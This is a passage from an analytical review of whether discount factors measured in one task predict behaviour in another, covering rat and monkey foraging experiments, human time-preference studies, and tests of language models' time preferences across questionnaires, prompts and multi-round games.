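An agent's discounting may also change with what has happened to it. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume a constant γ in their method, but suggest that an agent may look more or less far ahead after a winning streak, and that institutions may change interest rates in response to past transactions. They propose a "discount machine", which would track the history of an interaction and supply a discount factor based on it.

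For example, a gambler might have a γ of 0.5 normally and 0.9 after three wins in a row. Normally the gambler would take 6 now over 10 at the next step, which implies that γ is at most 0.6. After three wins the gambler would turn down 8 now to wait for the 10, which implies that γ is at least 0.8. No constant γ fits both choices. Present bias can't explain the difference either, because both offers compare a reward now with one at the next step. An observer who recorded the wins could infer a separate range of γ for each situation. Such an agent could be rational under Pitis's axioms if the state included its recent results.

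But the observer then has to learn several discount factors and the events that trigger them. Someone who never saw the gambler win three times in a row would know nothing about the higher γ, and the same problem arises with Pitis's varying discounts. A machine with enough internal states could also assign a new γ to every choice, which would fit almost any record without predicting anything. To guard against this, an observer could fit the machine to part of the record and test it on the rest. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues suggest learning such machines with existing methods for inferring automata, but leave this to future work.

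## Do discount rates measured in animals and people carry over to other tasks?

A monkey that chooses one sip of water now over two sips in five seconds seems very impatient. If it has the same discount factor γ across tasks, it should be just as impatient when it forages, and so be reluctant to leave a nearly empty bush for a full one farther away, for example. Animal experiments can test this more cleanly than most human data because the experimenter sets every reward and delay, and the animal can't borrow against future rewards.

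### Choosing and foraging

In the standard intertemporal choice task, an animal repeatedly chooses between a smaller reward that comes sooner and a larger one that comes later. In a patch-leaving task, it collects rewards that shrink with each harvest and decides when to travel to a fresh patch. In another foraging task, the animal meets one item at a time and either waits for it or rejects it and moves on.

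Biologists often assume that evolution has favoured animals that gain the most food per unit of time. Delay matters to such a rate maximiser only because it takes up time in which the animal could get other rewards. In the choice task, it divides each reward by the length of the whole trial, including any pause after the reward. Many experimenters adjust that pause so that both options take equally long, and a rate maximiser should then always take the larger reward. When it meets items one at a time, it should accept only those that yield more food per second than it could get by moving on.

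Under the marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch once the next harvest would yield less per second than the average for the whole environment, including travel. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, used a patch that first gave a rat 90 microlitres of sugar water, then 8 less with each further harvest. Each harvest took 10 seconds, as did travel to a fresh patch. Four harvests and one journey yield 312 microlitres in 50 seconds, or 6.24 per second. A fifth harvest would yield only 5.8 per second, so the rat should leave after four.

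An agent that discounts future rewards should stay longer in its current patch, because it can harvest there now but has to travel to reach a full one. The table compares a rate maximiser with an agent whose discount factor γ is 0.5 per ten seconds.

| Environment | Harvests by rate maximiser | Harvests by discounter |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 7 |
| Travel takes 30 seconds | 6 | 10 |
| All rewards and times are doubled | 4 | 9 |

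An agent that maximizes its reward rate and one that discounts future rewards both stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer, so changing the travel time can't show which kind of agent is being observed. Doubling all the rewards and times can, because it leaves every reward rate the same but makes the discounting agent wait twice as long for the next patch.

### A rate maximiser that looks like a discounter

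In the choice task, the two kinds of agent can be impossible to distinguish. Suppose each trial ends with a pause of c seconds, whichever reward the animal took. A rate maximiser then ranks a reward of x after t seconds by x/(t + c). Multiplying by c doesn't change the ranking, and gives

x/(1 + t/c)

This is the hyperbolic rule with k = 1/c. If the pause c is 5 seconds, an animal that doesn't discount at all will appear to have a k of 0.2 per second.

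A k inferred with a 5-second pause will not carry over to a task with a different pause. An observer with a k of 0.2 would predict that the animal takes a reward of 5 after 3 seconds over a reward of 10 after 15 seconds. This is correct with the 5-second pause, but if the pause lasts 20 seconds, the larger reward gives more per second, so the animal waits for it.

Misunderstanding the pause can have a similar effect. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015) used a choice task in which every trial lasted 6 seconds, followed by a 1-second interval. A reward of 212 microlitres after 5 seconds gave about 30 microlitres per second, and a reward of 97 after 1 second gave about 14. But a monkey that overlooked the pause between the reward and the end of the trial would think the smaller reward took only 2 seconds in all and the larger one 6. It would expect 48 microlitres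 per second from the smaller reward and 35 from the larger, and would take the smaller. A discount rate (k) of 1 per second would describe that monkey's choices perfectly, even though they came from a mistaken belief about the task.

Earlier experiments support this explanation. Kane and colleagues report that animals became more willing to wait when experimenters signalled the length of the pause or marked its end with a small extra reward.

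### Monkeys that left earlier than expected

Blanchard and Hayden gave four male rhesus monkeys a patch-leaving task and a choice task on the same days. Each monkey did 500 patch-leaving trials, then 200 choice trials, then more patch leaving until it had drunk its allowance. In the choice task, the monkey chose by looking at one of two coloured bars, whose heights showed the delays. In the patch-leaving task, the first harvest gave 333 microlitres of fluid after 0.6 seconds, and each later harvest gave about 22 microlitres less than the one before. A monkey that left the patch had to wait 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the day.

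Blanchard and Hayden fitted a discount rate, k, to each day's choices and used it to predict when the monkey would leave a patch. They compared this prediction with that of rate maximisation, which has no parameters to fit. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, and a positive gap means that the monkey left earlier than the theory predicts.

| Monkey | k per second | Delay that halves a reward's worth | Gap from discounting prediction | Gap from rate-maximising prediction |
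|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.77 | 1.3 seconds | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.43 | 2.3 seconds | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| H | 0.50 | 2.0 seconds | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| J | 0.38 | 2.6 seconds | 0.70 | −0.09 |

All four monkeys left much earlier than their k implied, so they were more patient when foraging. Three stayed slightly longer than a rate maximiser would, and the fourth did not differ measurably from one. The last column may make rate maximisation look more accurate than it is, because it measures the reward lost per second, and an animal can stay too long without losing much. In the rat example, harvesting seven times instead of four lowers the reward rate by only about 7 per cent. But the discounting prediction fails whether or not rate maximisation is a good alternative.

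Blanchard and Hayden also checked whether a monkey stayed too long in patches on days when it discounted more steeply. The correlations were −0.22, 0.23, −0.30 and 0.24, and none was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the early leaving, because the monkeys worked for only 12 to 30 days each, and if a monkey's true impatience hardly changes from day to day, most of the variation in its daily k is noise and wouldn't predict how long it stays.

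Researchers commonly fit a new discount factor for each task. Blanchard and Hayden think this practice "raises troubling questions about the meaning of discount factors", since a real time preference should be stable across tasks. They conclude that the foraging task measures the monkeys' time preferences better than the choice task, because it resembles problems monkeys evolved to solve and because monkeys seem to misunderstand the choice task. If they are right, each monkey may have a stable γ close to 1 that the choice task fails to measure. The experiment shows that a k fitted to one task can mispredict behaviour in another, but not that the animals lack a stable discount factor.

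### Rats that were too patient, and rats that were not patient enough

Carter and Redish found a similar mismatch in 2016, when rats valued time differently on economically equivalent versions of the two tasks. Rats can also be too patient when foraging. *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats* (2013) describes experiments in which rats met food items one at a time and could wait for each or move on. They often waited so long that they got less food than they would have by skipping the items with long delays. A model in which rats disliked turning food down could account for this, but neither discounting nor foraging theory could.

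In an MDP, the rats' dislike of rejecting an item belongs in the reward function, as a negative reward. An observer who left it out would have to attribute the waiting to patience, and would overestimate how long the rats would wait in a task where they had nothing to reject. The size of the negative reward would also have to vary, because the rats were more sensitive to rejecting items in richer environments.

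Kane and colleagues thought that earlier attempts to predict foraging from choices might have failed because the models were too simple. Those models usually had a single discounting parameter and, when fitted to the choice task, included only the next reward. They ran five patch experiments, each comparing two versions of the task. One group of eight rats did the first four experiments, and another eight did the last.

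| Change to the task | Rate maximiser's response | Rats' average response |
|---|---|---|
| Travel takes 30 seconds, not 10 | Stays longer | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| Rewards shrink twice as fast | Leaves earlier | Left 2.6 harvests earlier |
| All rewards and times are doubled | None | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| Three seconds of each wait come before the reward, not after | None | Left 2.3 harvests earlier |
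| The wait after each reward is 12 seconds, not 3 | Leaves earlier | Left 1.4 harvests earlier |

In the first three experiments, the rats also stayed an average of two to four harvests longer than a rate maximiser would. Discounting can explain both these long stays and why the rats left earlier when part of the wait came before the reward, whereas a dislike of leaving could explain only the long stays. The last row shows that rats did notice the wait after a reward, at least when its length was fixed, so complete ignorance of that wait can't explain their impatience.

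The eight rats from the last patch experiment then did a choice task. They chose between a reward of 40 microlitres after 1 second and a reward of 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after 1 to 6 seconds. In one version, a longer delay before the reward made the whole trial longer. In the other, a shorter pause after the reward kept the trial the same length, so a rat maximising its reward rate would have ignored the delay. The delay still deterred the rats in this second version, though less than in the first.

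Kane and colleagues compared models with different kinds of discounting, misjudged time and dislike of leaving. The best in both tasks was a form of present bias in continuous time, which multiplies a reward after t seconds by

ωe^(−at) + (1 − ω)e^(−bt)

The first term falls steeply with delay, the second falls gently, and ω is the weight on the first. This model had the best score even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

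However, Kane and colleagues fitted new values of a, b and ω for each experiment, so the good fits show that one formula can describe behaviour in both tasks, but not that the same values work in both. To test whether the values carry over, they fitted the model to two-thirds of the data from one task for each of the eight rats that did both, and measured how well it predicted the remaining third of the data from each task.

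| Behaviour to predict | Rats better predicted by the other task's parameters | Rats better predicted by the same task's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two rewards | 3 | 5 |
| Leaving patches | 0 | 8 |

In rats, parameters fitted to foraging predicted behavior in the choice task about as well as parameters fitted to the choice task itself. Parameters fitted to the choice task did worse at predicting foraging for every rat, and this direction had also failed in monkeys. They predicted that rats would leave patches sooner than they did, and that monkeys would leave later than they did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, no single correction for "foraging patience" could fix both.

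Kane and colleagues also refitted the amount of randomness in each rat's decisions to the new task, because the two models represented randomness differently. This made the test somewhat easier, since an observer who had never seen the rat in that task couldn't have done the refitting. For six of the eight rats, a choice model that considered only the next reward predicted patch leaving better than one that considered all future rewards, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

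The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for their different conclusions. Blanchard and Hayden tested monkeys and transferred a one-parameter hyperbolic curve, while Kane and colleagues tested rats and used a more flexible curve. The monkeys faced new rewards and delays on every trial, while the rats had the same ones for 20 trials, including 10 on which they had to sample each option.

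### Matching averages and matching individuals

A reviewer of the rat paper objected that it did not convincingly show that a rat's performance in one task predicts its performance in the other, and suggested checking whether parameters correlated across rats. Average discount factors can be similar in two tasks even if a rat's γ in one task doesn't predict its γ in the other. If one rat has a γ of 0.6 when choosing and 0.8 when foraging, and another has 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 in both tasks, but assuming that each rat keeps the same γ would give the wrong value for both.

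In the published exchange, Kane and colleagues replied that a correlation between parameters wouldn't prove that one task predicts the other, and that with eight rats, the true correlation would have to be 0.83 for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They still tested for correlations, and found one of 0.61 between the effects of the wait after a reward in the two tasks, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Some of the model's parameters also correlated strongly, but not significantly after a correction for multiple tests.

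Another reviewer, Vijay Namboodiri, argued that rate maximisation over a limited period could explain the same broad pattern if rats gave too little weight to the wait after each reward. Kane and colleagues did not test that exact model, but they found that a simpler one, in which rats underestimate the wait, fitted less well than their own. If Namboodiri is right, a discount rate fitted to a rat's behaviour would be a by-product of how far ahead the rat calculates and how well it perceives pauses, and an observer would need to know both to predict its choices in another task.

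### People waiting seconds for cents

Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2017), in *Rate maximization and hyperbolic discounting in human experiential intertemporal decision making*, gave people both kinds of task with matching rewards and delays. They recruited 93 people at a German university and kept 81, excluding the others for reasons such as choosing by favourite colour or against their own preferences. Participants learned the delays by waiting through them and kept the money they earned.

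In the standard version, participants chose between 5 cents after a short delay and 10 cents after a longer one. In the patch version, they received 5 cents after the short delay, then either waited for another 5 cents or started the next trial. Each trial included a 5-second pause. The table shows what a rate maximiser and a hyperbolic discounter would do. The limits on k are calculated from the delays and differ slightly from the paper's rounded values.

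| Delay of 5 cents | Delay of 10 cents | Rate maximiser takes | Discounter takes the 10 cents in standard version if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 cents | Any value |
| 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 cents | Below 0.25 |
| 3 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 cents | Below 0.11 |
| 9 seconds | 11 seconds | 10 cents | Any value |
| 9 seconds | 21 seconds | 10 cents | Below 0.33 |
| 9 seconds | 31 seconds | 5 cents | Below 0.08 |

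A discounter with a k between 0.11 and 0.25 makes the same choice as a rate maximiser in every row. The earlier formula implies this, since a 5-second pause gives a k of 0.2. People who discounted more steeply tended to choose the option with the higher reward rate more often, because in two of the six rows a very patient person waits too long.

Participants' values of k in the two versions correlated at 0.34, which is evidence of some stability. But the patch version is a poor test of k. In the second row, for example, a participant who has just received 5 cents can get 5 more in 7 seconds by staying, or in 8 seconds by starting the next trial. Anyone who prefers money sooner will stay, whatever their k. In every row, the better option was the same for all values of k, so k could affect only how consistently people chose it. The fitted values reflect this problem, with a median of 1, the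 highest value in the reported range. Part of the correlation may therefore come from people who were consistent or careless in both versions.

People also didn't do better in the foraging task, as the monkeys had. They chose the option with the higher reward rate a median of 64 per cent of the time in the standard version and 60 per cent in the patch version, and people's scores in the two versions were not significantly correlated. Seinstra and colleagues found that rate maximisation fitted the choices slightly better than hyperbolic discounting. In the standard version, however, rate maximisation is the same as hyperbolic discounting with k fixed at 0.2, so its better fit may come from the smaller penalty for having one fewer parameter.

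The participants then answered a common questionnaire with 27 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum today and up to €85 after 7 to 186 days. The discount rates from the questionnaire had correlations of only 0.21 and 0.16 with those from the two versions of the task, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

The size of the rates did not carry over either. The median k was about 0.1 per second in the standard version, or 8,640 per day, compared with 0.01 per day in the questionnaire. At the first rate, €80 in a week would be worth about a tenth of a cent today. At the second, it would be worth about €75. So correctly converting the length of a step is not enough to carry a rate from one task to another. Someone who dislikes waiting ten seconds at a screen when there is more money to earn won't necessarily refuse to wait a week for €80.

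### Different goods

The monkeys, rats and people in these experiments could earn only one good at a time, but discounting may also differ between goods. *Shallow discounting of delayed cocaine by male rhesus monkeys* (2016) reports that when monkeys chose between delayed cocaine and immediate food, delay reduced the value of cocaine less than that of delayed food. Someone who had measured a monkey's discounting only with food would have underestimated how long it would wait for cocaine.

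Borrowing money can hide a person's impatience, but people can't borrow or lend exercise or good health in the same way. A person's discount rate for money may therefore predict their choices about effort, health or food poorly, even if their underlying γ is the same for all of them.

Everyday choices often combine losses and gains, whereas most laboratory tasks offer a choice between two gains. Exercise, for example, is unpleasant now and beneficial later. *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices* suggests that this mismatch is one reason laboratory discount rates correlate only modestly with behaviour outside the laboratory. Correcting for it would require knowing how people discount losses and gains and how they weigh one against the other.

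### Smoking, saving and flossing

*Individual laboratory-measured discount rates predict field behavior* (2008) measured the discount rates of 555 people and compared them with everyday behaviours and outcomes such as exercise, smoking and body mass index. No single behaviour or outcome had a correlation above 0.28 with the discount rate, and many correlations were close to zero. Even so, the discount rate predicted behaviour at least as well as any other variable in the data, including sex, age and education.

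A correlation of 0.28 means that one measure accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. If both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average impatience has about a 59 per cent chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. A correlation of this size can help a health service predict which of two large groups will smoke more, but it gives little help in predicting whether a particular person smokes.

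The correlations were higher, at 0.09 to 0.38, when the researchers combined several behaviours. We'd expect this if each behaviour depends slightly on impatience and mostly on causes of its own, because those other causes partly cancel out. For example, if ten behaviours each have a correlation of 0.15 with the discount rate and 0.1 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.34 with the discount rate. But the correlation is still only 0.15 when predicting a single behaviour.

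A larger and more recent study had similar results. In *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?*, Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) asked 1,308 people about 36 behaviours, from retirement saving to flossing, and collected data twice, 4.5 months apart. Time preference was significantly but modestly related to about half of the behaviours, even after the researchers controlled for 15 other characteristics. It ranked in the middle of the 16 possible predictors. The behaviours were self-reported, so errors in what people remembered or admitted may have weakened the relationships.

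Among 7,127 participants in the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, time preferences were significantly related to the outcomes researchers examined but predicted them poorly for individuals. In a sample this large, even weak relationships can be statistically significant.

A correlation can also be the wrong measure for predicting a choice. Suppose everyone's yearly γ is exactly 0.2 lower for food than for money. The two would correlate perfectly, but an observer who used a person's γ for money to predict their choices about food would often be wrong. A prediction can also succeed without any correlation. In the first row of the table of cents and seconds, every discounter should take the 10 cents, so an observer can predict the choice without knowing how a person's k compares with other people's. Accuracy depends on whether the error in the discount rate is large enough to cross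 an indifference point, and none of these correlations measures that.

Weak correlations also don't prove that people lack a stable γ. Surveys rarely measure how much each person values a cigarette now or good health later, and a patient person may smoke because they enjoy it a lot. The monkeys' early departures from patches are harder to explain this way, because the monkeys received the same liquid in both tasks, in amounts that Blanchard and Hayden had measured.

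## Do time preferences measured in language models carry over to other tasks?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write answers to prompts. Its "discount factor", γ, could mean any of three numbers.

| Number | Where it comes from | One step is, for example |
|---|---|---|
| γ used in training | An engineer chooses it | A word or an action |
| Discount rate for dated payments | The model's answers to questions such as "$100 now or $110 in a year?" | A month or a year |
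| Weight on later outcomes | The value that best fits the model's actions over several steps | A round of a game |

The discount factor used to train a model can differ from the ones implied by its advice and by its play in a game. Suppose an engineer trains a model with a discount factor (γ) of 1, so that a reward at the end of a long task counts in full. The model may still advise a user to take $100 now over $103 next year, because its training data contains a lot of financial advice that recommends this. In a game, the same model may take as much as it can in the first round because it fails to predict what will happen later. Anyone who measures one of these discount factors needs separate evidence that it predicts the others.

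### Choosing between dated payments

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, measured the time preferences of 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each prompt told the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers raised the later sum in small steps and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

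A perfectly consistent agent would take the $100 whenever the later sum was below some threshold and wait whenever it was above. Fish and colleagues tried every yearly interest rate from 0 to 20 per cent, in steps of 0.1, and chose the one that best fit each model's choices. They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if its choices fit that rate perfectly. To check ability, they told most of the models which interest rate to use and measured how often the models chose correctly.

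| Model | Implied yearly interest rate | Reliability | Accuracy when told the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The highest and lowest rates in the table are also the highest and lowest of all 16, and correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.9 and 0.96, respectively. At these rates, GPT-5 mini would usually wait a year for $108 rather than take $100 now, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would usually take the $100. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability below 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher.

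Predicting a model's choices at a new delay also requires its discount rates to agree across delays. Suppose a model switches from taking $100 now to waiting when the later payment rises from $104 to $105 for a one-year delay, and from $150 to $151 for a five-year delay. The first switch implies a yearly γ of at least 0.952 and the second a yearly γ of about 0.92, so no constant γ fits both, even though both switches are sharp.

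Fish and colleagues tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The name had no significant effect on the implied discount rate, while the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation. This is some evidence that the rates are stable, but a name gives a model little reason to change its advice.

It is less clear what the rate measures. A good adviser would compare each offer with what the user could earn by investing the $100, so a rate of 5 per cent may reflect the model's estimate of interest rates rather than its own impatience. The rate could then predict the model's financial advice well but its behaviour in a game badly. Fish and colleagues found that another of their scores, which measures how a model trades efficiency against equality when assigning work, was related to the model's political slant. That is encouraging for their general approach, but it doesn't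 show that the patience score predicts anything outside the questionnaire.

Another questionnaire suggests much steeper discounting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 27 choices to fit a hyperbolic discount rate, k. It reports that the models' k was three to eight times lower than people's k of about 0.013 per day.

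| Source of the rate | Worth now of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|
| People, 27 choices | $43 |
| Models, 27 choices | $70 to $86 |
| Models, Fish and colleagues' questions | $97 to $99 |

Both sets of models are more patient than people, but using the discount rate from one questionnaire to predict answers to the other would produce large errors. The two groups of researchers tested different models, so the difference in rates may come from the models, the questions or both. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that writing out its reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) more present-biased, but made one with 8 billion more patient.

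### Choices that no discount factor explains

A researcher can calculate a discount rate from almost any set of answers, including ones that don't follow a discounting rule. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models demand a larger premium for a longer wait, which is a basic sign of discounting. They gave models with 4 to 70 billion parameters choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, and estimated how the chance of waiting depended on the delay and the percentage premium.

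Most of the models did not show the expected pattern. For Qwen3-4B, even when it reasoned before answering, the estimated premium fell as the delay grew. Suppose a model requires 20 per cent extra to wait two weeks but only 10 per cent extra to wait six. It would choose $100 now over $115 in two weeks, but would wait six weeks for the same $115. No γ below 1 can explain this, and neither can hyperbolic discounting or present bias, because under all of them a reward is worth less the later it arrives.

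The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more for longer waits. But the amount it required depended on whether it reasoned first, so an observer would need to know which mode it was in. Tak and colleagues' estimates also leave out the size of the payments, so a model that responds strongly to size may look less orderly than it is.

Given these results, an observer should check for an orderly pattern before using a model's fitted γ to predict anything. The results don't contradict the high reliability scores that Fish and colleagues found, because that study mostly tested larger commercial models.

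A model that chooses consistently may still fail when the environment changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years, before which only the $20,000 could arrive. The later reward then contributes nothing, so any γ above 0 predicts that the model will take the $20,000.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the most closely studied model, chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward, although its choices had been stable under reordering when there was no deadline. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time. The prediction fails for the others because they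 don't reliably choose the better option, so a more accurate γ would not help.

### When an instruction changes the discount factor

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can change a model's time preference. They gave 12 models lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first choice where the model would take the later payment. From the answer they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and compared the results.

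Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. Both also became more patient when told they were a finance minister, and less patient when told they were living through a national disaster. Several other models, including GPT-4o, discounted more rather than less when told to be future-oriented. None of the 12 models responded systematically to being told they lived in Iran, the USA or Europe.

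If one sentence in the prompt can move a model's discount factor, γ, across most of the measurable range, the observer has to treat the prompt as part of the agent. A γ inferred while a model is acting as a finance minister may predict its later choices in that role, but not its choices as an ordinary assistant. A gambler's discount factor might similarly change after three wins, but with a model the observer can usually read the cause in the prompt.

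Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have a stable γ. Each answer is just a number from 1 to 8, so a model could repeat the same number without comparing the payments. To rule that out, a researcher could reorder the questions or change the amounts so that the same γ would lead to a different answer.

### Looking for time preference inside a model

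If one internal mechanism produced a model's time preference in many tasks, that would be a reason to expect the preference to carry over to others. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 using activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed, which would show that the component helps cause it.

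The components with the largest effects were in the middle and upper layers. In layer 24, a component that moves information between words in the prompt had a particularly strong effect. Three other methods also pointed to layers 17 to 35.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the model's preference directly by adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22, which multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The same kind of intervention shifted the model's open-ended writing from immediate problems to strategic planning. This suggests that the mechanism affects more than one kind of task, although the writing got worse when the added pattern was too strong.

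These experiments locate activity that affects whether the model favours the near or distant future, but they don't show that its discount factor γ stays the same between tasks. Layers 19 to 31 also contain information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so they aren't devoted to time preference. The causal tests covered one small model and mainly one financial task.

### Inferring discounting from actions over several steps

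A model answering a questionnaire has to compare payments, while in a task with several steps it also has to plan. Suppose a job seeker receives one offer per period, which pays either 1 or 2 in every period from then on, with equal chances. Rejecting an offer means earning nothing in that period. Waiting for the better job is worthwhile if the job seeker's discount factor, γ, exceeds 2/3, so an observer can learn about γ from the offers the job seeker rejects.

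In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) report that Thomas Cook and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' effective discounting from a sequential job-search task. Such an estimate reflects some planning, so it may predict behaviour in other multi-step tasks better than a discount rate inferred from choices between payments at different dates. But a model that accepts the first job offer may be impatient, or it may have failed to consider that a better offer could follow.

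Abels and colleagues tried to allow for such failures in their own study, which directly tests prediction across environments. They used three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) and three games. In each game, the model played with a scripted partner for one to five rounds. Each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Game | What the players choose | Conflict |
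|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | How many tokens to contribute | Each token returns less than one to the giver, but normally more than one to the two players together |
| Collective-risk dilemma | How many tokens to contribute | If the total is too low, both may lose some of the tokens they kept that round |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | How much effort to put into using a shared resource | Using more can pay now, but leaves less for later rounds and may make the resource collapse |

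The players' choices also helped or harmed the environment, but this effect did not change their earnings. Abels and colleagues used 24 persona profiles to tell the model what to care about, such as only its own payoff, or its own payoff and the environment equally. One profile described indifference to everything, so they left it out of the comparisons with instructed preferences. For each game they created 500 scenarios with different returns, lengths and partners, and told the model how its partner would behave.

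They then inferred what each model with each persona valued and how it made decisions. Four numbers described its preferences: its weights on material payoffs, on equality and on the environment, and how it divided the material weight between itself and its partner. Five more described its behaviour:

- γ, the weight on changes in the next round compared with the current one
- ω, the chance of considering only the current round
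- the precision with which its choices followed the values it should assign to them
- its tendency to repeat its previous action
- ε, the chance of choosing completely at random

The probability of choosing action a is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a) + ωp_one(a)] + ε/11

Here p_full comes from planning to the end of the game with discount factor γ, and p_one comes from considering only the current round. Both include the precision and the tendency to repeat. The last term divides the random choices equally among the 11 actions.

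### How a game can reveal γ

The public goods game shows how γ can be separated from the payoffs. Suppose the partner copies the model's previous contribution, and each token contributed gives the other player 0.7. If the contributor gets back 0.6 per token, a model that contributes one token loses 0.4 now and gains 0.7 in the next round. A self-interested model should contribute if γ exceeds 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the contributor gets back 0.9 instead, the model loses 0.1 now, and the threshold falls to about 0.14.

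| Model that always picks the action it values most | Early round, cost 0.4 | Early round, cost 0.1 | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, γ = 0.9 | Contributes | Contributes | Keeps |
| Self-interested, γ = 0.3 | Keeps | Contributes | Keeps |
| Self-interested, considers only the current round | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Values both payoffs equally, γ = 0 | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |

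In the first column, a patient self-interested model and an impatient generous one behave identically, which illustrates the familiar difficulty of telling γ apart from the rewards. The last round distinguishes them because a self-interested model then has no reason to contribute. Changing the cost distinguishes a low γ from a failure to plan. Abels and colleagues varied the game's length and returns, so their data can help distinguish these explanations. They acknowledge that fitting everything together still doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

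### Predicting choices in another game

To test transfer, Abels and colleagues applied all the numbers fitted in one game to another without adjustment. They recalculated the value of each action under the new rules, then predicted the model's choices. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that assumed the model would pursue its instructed preferences optimally.

| Measure of prediction | Transferred model compared with the benchmark |
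|---|---|
| How often the most likely action was the one chosen | Better in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk game |
| Probability given to the action chosen | Better in every case |
| Probabilities across the range of actions, counting near misses as smaller errors | Better in every case |
| Match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Better except from the common-pool game to the public goods game |
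| Match between predicted and actual payoffs, inequality and environmental effects | Mixed |

The first row is the fairest comparison. The benchmark gives almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks highest, so it scores very badly on the second measure whenever a model chooses a different action. A transferred model can beat the benchmark on that measure just by allowing for mistakes.

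Transfer modestly reduced accuracy in a few cases. This happened when Abels and colleagues predicted Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and when they used Muse's choices in that game to predict its contributions to the public good. For all three models, transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game also predicted overall outcomes less accurately than the benchmark did.

The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both the public goods game and the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues suggest this is because it shares a feature with each. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and crossing a threshold can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

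Estimates of what the models valued differed between games, which may explain some of the failures. When the persona cared only about the environment, the average fitted weight on the environment was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Predictions for another game based on the common-pool estimate would therefore give the environment far too little weight.

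### What the transfer reveals about γ

The success of these predictions can't be credited to γ, because Abels and colleagues always transferred it with the other eight numbers. A transferred model could predict well with the wrong γ if it had the right preferences or made the right allowance for mistakes. Within each game, they also tested a model that assumed nearly perfect choice and planning to the end. Its predictions were worse, but it removed discounting along with all the other departures from optimal behaviour, so this test doesn't isolate γ either.

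Many of the choices didn't depend on γ. If games of one to five rounds were equally common, a third of all decisions came in a last round, where there were no later payoffs to discount. In the public goods and collective-risk games, an earlier choice affects later rounds only if the partner reacts to it or the model's utility depends on the gap between the players' payoffs. With a partner who always contributes 5, for example, a model that maximizes only its own payoff should make the same choice whether its γ is 0.1 or 0.9.

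When choices contain little information about the discount factor, γ, the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions. Abels and colleagues started with a distribution for γ that has a mean of 0.8 and gives more weight to values near 1. They report the fitted preferences but not the fitted discount factors, so readers can't check whether a model's γ was similar across the three games.

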